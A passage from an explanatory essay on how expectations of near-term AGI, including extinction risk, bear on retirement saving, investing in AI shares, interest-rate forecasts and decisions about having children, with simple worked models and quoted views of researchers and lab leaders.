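Not paying into a pension is also weaker evidence of despair than it seems. Marketplace reported in 2023 that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI, was skipping his 401(k) because he wanted money he could get at quickly in a disaster, such as an armed conflict involving AI. Two years later, Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* said that Hendrycks expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired. But in the Atlantic article it summarised, he expected everything to be automated by then, if people were still around. The forum post *You can't really bet on doom* adds that some people who don't save are just bad at saving.

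For many American employees, fear of AI isn't a good reason to skip a 401(k). If an employer matches contributions dollar for dollar, an employee who contributes $1,000 has $2,000. If she leaves the company and withdraws the money early, the usual 10% penalty leaves her with $1,800 before income tax, compared with $1,000 if she had taken the money as salary. The match has to be hers to keep when she leaves, and she may not be able to withdraw the money before then, but she can benefit without expecting to reach 65.

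### How much to save

A small model can separate the three beliefs. A woman works in one period and retires in the next. She earns 1 while working and saves *s* of it, so she spends 1 − *s*. In retirement she spends her savings, which earn no interest, plus any later income, *y*, such as a state pension or part-time wages. The chance that she retires in a world where money still matters is *q*. Otherwise she is dead, or so rich that her savings make no difference.

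If her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending, each doubling adds the same amount, whether she is poor or comfortable. She then chooses *s* to maximise

log(1 − *s*) + *q* log(*s* + *y*).

Saving slightly more lowers her satisfaction now by 1/(1 − *s*) per extra unit saved, and raises her later satisfaction by *q*/(*s* + *y*) per unit on average. At the best choice the two are equal, which gives *s* = (*q* − *y*)/(1 + *q*). If *y* is larger than *q*, the formula gives a negative number, meaning she would rather borrow than save, so she saves nothing.

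| What she expects | *q* | *y* | Share of income saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary retirement | 1 | 0.4 | 30% |
| Even odds that money won't matter | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7% |
| Money will matter, but she will have no later income | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Even odds that money won't matter, and no later income if it does | 0.5 | 0 | 33% |

If she expects even odds of extinction but can still count on later income, her saving falls from 30% to 7%. If she also expects AI to end that income, the expected loss more than offsets the effect of extinction risk, and she saves 33%. With no later income, she saves more than 30% as long as *q*, her chance of survival, is above about 43%.

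These figures depend on how much she minds being poor. If her satisfaction is minus one divided by her spending, which gives more weight to poverty than the logarithm does, the figures in the two rows with even odds become 18% and 41%. The model also assumes she knows her later income, which in practice she would have to guess.

Gleave's choice fits the model well. He told Business Insider that he saves more because superintelligent AI could take people's jobs. If his 15% is the chance that he never needs a pension, *q* is 0.85. In the model, he would then save 24% of his income if he expected to earn 40% as much later, and 46% if he expected to earn nothing.

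Soares's choice fits too. If the risk of extinction is 50% over ten years and stays at the same yearly rate, someone 30 years from retirement has a 12.5% chance of reaching it. Saving is then worthwhile only if later income will be below 12.5% of present earnings, and Social Security alone pays most American workers more than that.

Yampolskiy argues that his 99.9% risk estimate still leaves a 0.1% chance of survival, and that he would rather not be poor if he survives. Taken literally, this supports saving about 0.1% of his income, not the maximum. A better argument for saving is that his estimate covers a century, and he will presumably retire long before it ends. If the risk is the same each year, it is about 6.7% a year, and he has a 25% chance of surviving the next 20 years. With no later income, he should then save about a fifth of what he earns. If he thinks most of the danger comes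 in the next decade, he should save much less.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a draft posted on a forum, proposes a simpler rule, which is to multiply your normal savings by the chance that AI will not have transformed the world by the time you retire. At even odds, the woman in the example would save 15%, which is too much if she keeps her later income and less than half of what she needs if she loses it. The author thinks the right figure is somewhat higher than the rule gives, and makes exceptions for people whose jobs AI will soon automate and people with generous employer matching.

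The author would donate most of what the rule frees up. Spending it on a bucket list makes sense only if you expect a bad outcome, because after a good one the same trips would be cheap. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon made the opposite choice in 2023. They told Marketplace that they were taking an expensive extra holiday and weren't saving for college because they didn't expect their children, then eight and six, to go.

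### Musk's advice

On a podcast in January 2026, Elon Musk told people not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "It won't matter". He expects AI and robots to make goods and services so plentiful that savings lose their purpose, and he predicts that everyone will have an income that buys whatever they want (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He also expects that within five years AI will give people better medical care than anyone gets now. Dagens PS reports that he held much the same view in October.

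His advice depends on more than fast economic growth. Olivia Mitchell, a pensions researcher at the Wharton School, objects that if AI makes the world richer, there is no guarantee that everyone gets a share. For example, robots could build houses cheaply and some people still couldn't afford the land.

In the model, how confident someone must be to follow Musk's advice depends on the income she would have later if he is wrong. If she can count on 0.4, she should save nothing once she is at least 60% sure that he is right. If she would have no later income, she should save 17% even when she is 80% sure. The people with the least to fall back on therefore have the most reason to ignore him. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had enough set aside to cover three months of expenses. Musk, the richest person in the world, loses nothing if he is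 wrong. Seven personal finance and AI experts told Business Insider in January that people should keep saving.

### Buying shares in AI

Gleave has put about half his portfolio into companies that could profit from AI. He holds shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, in the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix, and in a fund that tracks chip companies, according to Imera, a newspaper on the Greek island of Zakynthos. The other half is in global index funds. If AI turns out to be less important than he thinks, he expects to lose money on the AI shares but to have many years of wages to make up for it.

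Gleave's reasoning is that AI shares can insure people against losing their income to AI. In the example, suppose the woman has saved 0.3 and there are even odds that AI ends her later income. An index fund returns 0.3 either way, so she will have 0.3 if AI takes her job and 0.7 if it doesn't. Shares in AI companies double in the first case and become worthless in the second, so their average return is the same as the index fund's. If she splits her savings equally between the two, she has 0.45 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. Putting two-thirds in AI shares would give her 0.5 in both cases, so Gleave's half is close to the best mix on these invented numbers.

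The insurance pays out only if her shares rise. The profits from automation could go to unlisted companies, competition could drive those profits down, or governments could tax them away. Gleave works in AI safety, a field that might shrink if AI disappointed, so his wages and shares may be more closely linked than he assumes. Yampolskiy refuses to invest directly in labs that develop advanced AI.

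### What lab staff do with their shares

Employees of a private company usually can't sell their shares on an exchange, but some companies let them sell to investors at a set price in a tender offer. CNBC reported in October 2025 that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares in such an offer, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. That was about 64% of the $10.3 billion maximum OpenAI had authorised.

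People at OpenAI took the shortfall as a sign of confidence in the company, according to CNBC. Tax bills could also explain part of it, and the total doesn't show who sold or what they believed. Staff who expect OpenAI to become far more valuable have reason to hold their shares, while those who expect extinction have reason to sell and use the money soon. A researcher with no view about AGI may also sell to buy a house in San Francisco, or because nearly everything she owns is in one company.

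Lab shares insure staff against automation less well than Gleave's portfolio would. If AI replaces an OpenAI engineer because OpenAI has succeeded, her shares should rise as her salary stops. If a rival lab wins, she could lose both her salary and the value of her shares. She can get most of the insurance with less risk by selling some of her shares and buying stock in several AI companies. Jacob Coxon kept his OpenAI shares even while warning against the company.

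Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Pledges on that scale suggest that many staff don't expect to need most of their money, whether because they already have plenty, because they are generous or because of what they think AI will do.

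Short timelines make it urgent to turn such pledges into cash. A median date of 2030 implies a 16% chance of AGI each year, so a gift that takes two years to reach a charity has a 29% chance of arriving after AGI. Companies that go public commonly bar staff from selling shares for about six months. If Anthropic went public in November with the same restriction, its employees couldn't sell on the market before about May 2027, around when Amodei fears a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet.

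### Whether interest rates reveal a forecast

If enough people stopped saving because they expected AGI, interest rates would rise. People have little reason to save if they expect AGI to make them much richer or to kill them, and with fewer people willing to lend, borrowers would have to pay more. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that investors did not expect AGI soon, based on the real (after-inflation) interest rate on loans to governments lasting 30 years or more.

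Economists write the relationship as

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is economic growth. The term *ρ* measures how much people prefer having something now to having it later, including the chance that they won't be alive. The term *σ* measures how strongly they want to spread their spending evenly over time. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Extinction works through *ρ*. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving the year would gladly borrow $10 at any rate below 100%, since she expects to repay it only half the time.

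The full model assumes some chance each year that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If it arrives, the model assumes a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The table gives the model's predicted increase in the 30-year rate under different forecasts made at the start of 2023.

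| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 percentage points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |

The actual American rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, below even the 2.8% that the model predicts with no chance of transformative AI. Like many such models, it predicts rates that are too high overall, so the increases matter more than the totals. Real rates had never gone above 5% in the data the three economists used. The economists concluded that markets were firmly rejecting timelines of less than ten years. A typical lab leader's forecast today gives a higher yearly chance than the table's top row, so the model would predict an increase of more than 13 percentage points.

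Changing the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. Interest rates might therefore show that people expect an enormous change, but not whether they expect it to be good. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) describes a different problem with share prices. Safe AI could raise companies' future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. Dangerous AI would lower share prices. The net effect on share prices could go either way.

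There is some evidence for both halves of the theory. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth, although the data cover only a few decades and neighbouring years are far from independent. The economists rely on studies of individuals for the effect of expecting to die sooner. In Malawi, a new treatment for AIDS lengthened people's lives, and they saved more and spent more on schooling. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The people in these studies had a diagnosis or saw their neighbours' health change, which is much stronger evidence about how long they will live than a forecast about AI.

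If the market is wrong, someone with short timelines could profit by betting against bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. A fund of long-term American government bonds would lose about 60% if rates rose by three percentage points. Chow and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had written publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds. They also suggest borrowing at today's low rates to pay for work on AI safety.

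The most damaging criticism is that investors would have little reason to correct the error. Normally, investors who spot a wrong price trade until it is right. But an investor who bets on the end of the world can't spend the winnings, and if everyone becomes extremely rich, the winnings hardly matter. A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish says in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. The three economists reply that the bet pays off as soon as other people recognize the danger, unless AI takes over almost overnight. Investors are therefore betting on when the public will change its mind, which could be long after it should have.

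Another criticism is that growth can give people a reason to save, because it brings things that nobody can buy yet. Someone who expects a cure for ageing to go on sale in 2040, for example, has a strong reason to save. People would have less reason to save if AI only made more of what they already buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) separates these two kinds of growth and concludes that rates need not rise.

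But the woman in the example saves more when she expects AI to end her later income, and if millions of people did the same, interest rates would fall. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from PIMCO, a large manager of bond funds, gives this as one reason why AI could lower rates for some years even if it eventually speeds up growth. The other reason is that a faster-growing economy would make government debt easier to repay.

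Long-term US interest rates have tended to fall around major AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, found that yields on 10-, 20- and 30-year US government bonds typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, extended this to 30 releases by four labs up to December 2025. Yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, mostly after releases that forecasters on a public site saw as good news about the pace of AI.

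The two economists first suggested that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, or now saw less chance of extremes such as extinction or an end to scarcity. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post they wrote with the finance scholars Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that falling yields don't have to mean lower expectations of growth. Fear of job losses would also fit the pattern. The changes in yields are also tiny compared with the 13 points that short timelines should add, so they don't show that investors expect AGI within a few years. Low rates are decent evidence that most wealthy savers don't expect AGI to make their money pointless, but much weaker evidence that those savers are right.

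Company spending is a different measure of what people with money expect. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. The companies are therefore betting heavily on a productivity boom, though such a boom could still fall far short of AGI.

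## Having children and planning a family

A child born in 2027 will turn 18 in 2045, long after most lab leaders expect AGI. Anyone who shares their timelines and wants children has to decide without knowing what kind of world the children will grow up in. People decide very differently, partly because they have different outcomes in mind. One person who expects AGI in 2030 may fear extinction, another may fear that nobody will have a job, and a third may expect machines to do the housework.

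| Argument | Whose interests | Forecast it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The child's life may be cut short | The child's | Extinction within about 20 years |
| A short, happy childhood is better than none | The child's | None, but it assumes that death is the worst outcome |
| The child will never find work | The child's | Job loss, with little support for people who can't earn |
| The hardest years of parenting come first | The parents' | Extinction within a few years |
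| Parenting will be easier or safer later | The parents' | Abundance within a few years |
| Waiting may mean never having a child | The parents' | No AGI for some years |
| Parenting takes time from important work | Everyone else's | AGI soon, with an outcome that the parent's work can change |

### Whether a short life is fair to the child

Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston, argued in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024) that a reasonably happy life that ends early is better than never being born. She thinks most children enjoy life from about the age of one, so even five or ten years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Wallace (2025) wrote in *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* that Wise's essay expressed a new kind of parental anxiety.

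The answer Wise's children gave carries less weight than it seems to, because they already exist and have something to lose, while a child who is never conceived loses nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether creating a happy person is good in itself. Some think we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create new happy people. On that view, the good years don't count in favour of having a child, but any suffering still counts against it. Wise assumes that the worst outcome is death, not a dystopia or torture, and admits that she hasn't thought through the population ethics. Her argument is therefore much weaker if extinction would follow years of war and hunger than if it would be quick.

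Another objection is that a happy childhood depends on hope for the future, so happiness in a doomed world would be false. Parents of small children find this hard to believe, because a four-year-old enjoys a game for its own sake. The objection applies better to teenagers, who make plans. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother in North Carolina who believes that if AI development continues beyond human control, nothing she wanted for her 16-year-old daughter will happen.

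Some people think it is wrong to have children because nobody can consent to being born, an argument that does not depend on AI forecasts.

For everyone else, the forecast matters a great deal. The table below uses three people's estimates of extinction risk to calculate the chance that a baby born now would reach 18, ignoring other causes of death. One column keeps the yearly risk constant until the child is 18, and another drops it to zero after the period the estimate covers.

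| Estimate | Yearly risk | Reaches 18 if the risk continues | Reaches 18 if the danger passes | Average years lived before 18 if the risk continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic: 10% in ten years | 1.0% | 83% | 90% | 16.4 |
| Nate Soares, MIRI: 50% in ten years | 6.7% | 29% | 50% | 10.3 |
| David Krueger, Evitable: 50% in five years | 12.9% | 8% | 50% | 6.6 |

All three gave their estimates as "more than" a number, so they would put the child's chances somewhat lower than these. Krueger said only that extinction was possible within five years, so his row is the most pessimistic reading of his estimate. Of the three, only Hubinger works at a frontier lab, and by his estimate the child would very probably grow up.

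For most of history, about half of all children died before adulthood, and people still had them. An individual child would face the same odds if AI had a 50% chance of causing human extinction, but the comparison works less well for parents. If four children each have an independent 50% chance of surviving, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. With a 50% risk of extinction, there is a 50% chance that all four survive and a 50% chance that none does. Someone who wants children partly so that the family continues should therefore find that risk worse than a 50% risk to each child from a disease such as smallpox.

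### The early costs of parenting

Babies are exhausting, and many parents find raising a child more rewarding as the child gets older. Someone who expects a disaster within two years might reasonably not want to spend that time pregnant or short of sleep.

But this argument holds only under a very bleak forecast. Suppose a couple would find each of the first three years a net loss of 1 and each of the next 15 a net gain of 1. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant, having the child breaks even at a risk of about 20% a year, or a 68% chance of extinction within five years. Even Krueger's estimate in the table is well below that. If the first three years feel twice as bad, the break-even point falls to about 11% a year, between Soares's estimate and Krueger's. Some parents say the rewards begin within weeks, in which case the argument doesn't apply to them.

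The calculation leaves out fear, which may matter more. Krueger told Shammas that parents' wish to protect their children is one of the most powerful forces in the world. A parent who thinks extinction is as likely as not would spend years feeling unable to protect their child. Because this fear depends entirely on what the parent believes, it would be just as strong if the forecast were wrong.

### Waiting to find out

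Couples who wait a few years before deciding whether to have a child will know more about how AI is going, but fertility falls with age, and by then they may not be able to have one.

A hypothetical 35-year-old woman has an 85% chance of having a child if she starts trying now and a 60% chance if she waits until she is 40. On a timeline typical of lab leaders, AGI has a 16% chance of arriving each year, or 58% within those five years. This example assumes that if AGI arrives in that time, half of the cases go well and bring medicine that lets her have a child at any age, and the other half end in extinction.

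If AGI goes well, she can have a child whether or not she waited, and if it goes badly, no child of hers will grow up either way. Waiting therefore reduces her chances only in the 42% of cases in which AGI hasn't arrived. It lowers them by 25 percentage points in those cases, or about 10 points overall. Waiting also avoids a risk of up to 25% that she has a small child when the world ends, but if she agrees with Wise that a short childhood is worth having, avoiding that doesn't benefit the child.

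The expected loss from waiting depends heavily on her age, and also on AGI timelines. For a woman of 28, whose chances might fall only from 92% to 88%, the expected loss is less than two percentage points. Under the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast, which implies about a 2.1% chance of AGI a year, the 35-year-old's expected loss is about 22 points. Freezing her eggs would reduce the loss but not eliminate it, because frozen eggs don't always lead to a birth.

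People who expect AGI to bring abundance have a reason to delay having children only if they think it will come soon and include better fertility treatment. Otherwise, expecting abundance is a reason to have children whenever it suits them, since they would expect their children to live better than they do. Short timelines can even be a reason to have children sooner, because if 2030 is going to be chaotic, the parents of a three-year-old will have more attention to spare than the parents of a newborn.

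The forecasts may also be wrong, as most of the lab leaders' best-known dated predictions have been so far. Wise points out that many groups in history have wrongly believed the world was about to end, and she doesn't want a mistaken belief to keep her from preparing her children for a fairly normal life. She describes a friend whose parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was all right to have a child, given the risk of nuclear war, and the priest said yes. The story is appealing partly because the friend was born and can tell it, whereas a couple whose priest said no would have no grown child to speak about the decision. The fact that the war never came also doesn't show that the parents were wrong to worry.

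Someone who decides against children can't reverse that decision if 2045 arrives without a catastrophe, and a parent can't reverse theirs if the danger grows. People who come to regret not having children bear that loss themselves, but if having a child turns out to be the mistake, the child may bear most of the harm.

### Time away from work

People who work on AI safety sometimes argue that they shouldn't have children now because the next few years matter too much. Some people may apply the same reasoning to building the models, if they think their lab will handle AGI better than its rivals.

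Short timelines make this argument stronger, but by less than one might expect. Suppose a researcher with a 30-year career ahead of her loses a quarter of her working time for three years after having a child. If the chance of AGI is 16% each year, she loses about 10% of the work she can expect to do before AGI, compared with about 3% if the chance is 2.1%. These are averages, and her loss could be larger. If AGI came at the end of those three years, she would have lost a quarter of her work over that time.

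As with long hours, these figures matter only if her work changes the outcome. Someone who suspects their lab is making things more dangerous should not count lost hours as a loss to the world.

Wise thinks people can reasonably put the work first, or treat having a family as a personal choice they are free to make even if they lose some focus. She doubts that parenthood makes people more productive, especially mothers. She suggests paying for a lot of childcare, which a well-paid lab employee can afford more easily than most people, and thinks this is still better for children than not existing. She also warns that it would be corrosive if people in the field began to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication. In a workplace where staff already compete over hours, such a norm would put pressure on people who don't share the forecast.

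Another version of the argument is that children could themselves help solve the world's problems. This works only if AGI is a long way off, since a child born in 2027 will still be at primary school in 2035.

### Children without jobs

Even if AI doesn't threaten anyone's life, it could discourage people from having children. Mind Matters (2025), citing a New York Post article, reports that the computer scientist Subhash Kak expects birth rates to collapse because people will hesitate to have children who are "destined to be unemployed". The expense of raising children makes that prospect worse.

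The argument against having children because AI may leave them without careers is weakest where it assumes that a life without a job is a bad one. Wise passes on a friend's advice not to let children build their self-image around a career, because careers as we know them may well disappear. Many parents would love a child who could never do intellectual work because of a disability. If such a child can have a good life, the lack of a career can't by itself be a reason not to have a child. The more important question is whether people who can't earn will still have enough to live on, which depends on politics as much as on AI.

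The parents' own jobs are a more urgent problem than the child's. A child born in 2027 won't look for full-time work until the mid-2040s at the earliest, but the parents could lose their income and struggle to pay the rent while the child is still in nappies. In *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, Shapira and two Hollywood producers who have already lost their jobs to AI discuss whether it is still a good time to have children. One of the producers expects AI to kill people, but not everyone.

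Wise compares parents today with a family in 1750 training a child as a blacksmith when factories are coming. But she adds that 1750 would have been too early to stop teaching the trade, because factories took a long time to replace older kinds of work. The lesson parents draw will depend on whether they expect jobs to disappear in five years or 50.

### What people have decided

Krueger told Shammas that he has no children partly because he worries about what will happen if people lose control of AI systems. Dagens PS reports that he fears this could happen as early as this year or next. He doesn't work at a frontier lab, so his decision is weak evidence of what lab staff do. He also gave this as only part of his reason, so he might not have had children even if he had never heard of AGI.

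Zvi Mowshowitz is almost as pessimistic and has a family. He puts the risk of catastrophe at 70% and thinks much of it falls between two and 20 years from now, according to Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*. That period would cover most of the childhood of a baby born today.

Among lab leaders, Sam Altman has become a father while predicting superintelligence within a few years. He said his children will "never be smarter than AI", according to Fortune. In December 2025, he said on television that he couldn't imagine working out how to raise a newborn without ChatGPT, though he granted that people had managed for a long time (Truthout, *DaddyGPT?*). Such remarks promote his product, but they are also consistent with expecting superintelligence and expecting his child to live with it. He is also extremely rich, so the cost of raising children and the risk of losing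 a salary affect him less than they affect most parents.

An OpenAI employee writing for HoneyKids Asia expects that AI may seem as ordinary to their two-year-old son as a phone, and finds this both exciting and daunting. Lab staff who discuss their children in public tend to talk about how to raise them with AI, which is less private than whether to have them and easier to discuss under an employer's name.

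Parents outside the labs have mostly faced the question after their children were born. Molly Kinder, a mother of three and former researcher at the Brookings Institution think tank, was walking home from the school drop-off in September 2026 when she read insiders' warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. Kinder studies AI's effects on jobs, but Shammas reports that she reacted as a mother rather than as an expert. Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia, had thought hard about climate change but not superintelligence before having her son three and a half years earlier. She now describes the worry as a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind.

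In a poll taken around that time, 64% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become powerful enough to seriously threaten humanity's survival. That doesn't show that they expect it soon or that fear will lead them to have fewer children. September's warnings could not affect births before the summer of 2027.

### Raising children for an uncertain future

Wise expects enormous changes but has kept her children in ordinary school, partly because their experience of the pandemic made her think they wouldn't be happier at home. She tries to live as though life might be short. She travels with them more, even if they miss lessons, and the family got kittens.

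In a later essay, *Why we're still doing normal school*, Wise writes that schools prepare children for something like the present or the past. She says the local public school suits her children well, and she wants to leave room for things like music, cooking, sport and learning to tell reliable information from unreliable. Her approach makes sense under almost any forecast, because a child who enjoys cooking and has friends at school loses little whether or not AGI arrives in 2029. Wise's oldest child was 11 when she wrote the essay, and the approach may be harder to follow with a 16-year-old whose exams will soon determine where she studies.

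Wise is more cautious about AI itself. Some parents encourage their children to experiment with chatbots so that the children will be comfortable using them later. She thinks the risk that a child falls in love with a chatbot, or ends up in some other strange state of mind, outweighs the benefit.

Industry leaders also tend to recommend general abilities. In *Raising Kids in the Age of AI*, Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, recommends flexibility and critical thinking, and says that developing them takes "doing things that are hard". That advice assumes people will still do much of the thinking. Wise expects that in many futures nothing she teaches her children will matter much, so she prepares them for those where skills still matter.

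### No data on lab staff

There appear to be no public figures on how many children lab employees have, when they have them, or whether AGI timelines affect their decisions. Counting births at the labs would not show whether timelines influence those decisions, because staff differ from other people in many other ways that affect when they have families.

Many lab staff are young. Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic, and it is not unusual for a researcher in any field to be childless at that age. Lab staff are concentrated in expensive cities such as San Francisco and London, where people with long educations often have children late. High pay might raise their birth rate by making childcare and larger homes affordable, while long hours might lower it. The proportion of men and women at a company also matters, as does the number of staff who have moved far from parents who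 could help with a baby.

A useful study would compare lab employees with engineers of the same age, sex and income who live in the same cities but work on something else, such as payment software. If 30% of the engineers and 25% of the lab staff had a child within five years, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to ask about beliefs about AGI at the start to tell whether those beliefs had caused it.

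Asking people for their reasons is easier but less reliable. Asparouhova's *Cultivating agency* cites a 2020 survey in which one in four childless adults named climate change as a reason for not wanting children. A similar survey could ask lab staff about AI, but someone who never wanted children may find it easier to mention a global crisis than to say so.

Asparouhova thinks many such decisions come from a social movement's shared outlook rather than careful reasoning. She counts the people who worry about AGI among these movements and argues that people who lose faith in their power to solve the world's problems come to see children as victims. Krueger does not fit this theory easily, since he founded an organisation to stop the development he fears. In a footnote, she suggests that people worried about AGI may have great faith in what they can do now but little in what later generations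 will be able to do, which might explain cases like his.

If Asparouhova is right about agency, lab staff who believe they can make AGI safe should be more willing to have children than people who expect it equally soon but feel powerless. If fear of extinction matters most, the two groups should make similar choices when they give similar odds of extinction. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with a survey that asks separately when people expect AGI, how dangerous they think it will be and how much they feel they can influence it. They would also have to ask whether people wanted children before they heard of AGI, because many who join a lab in their twenties have not yet decided whether they want them.
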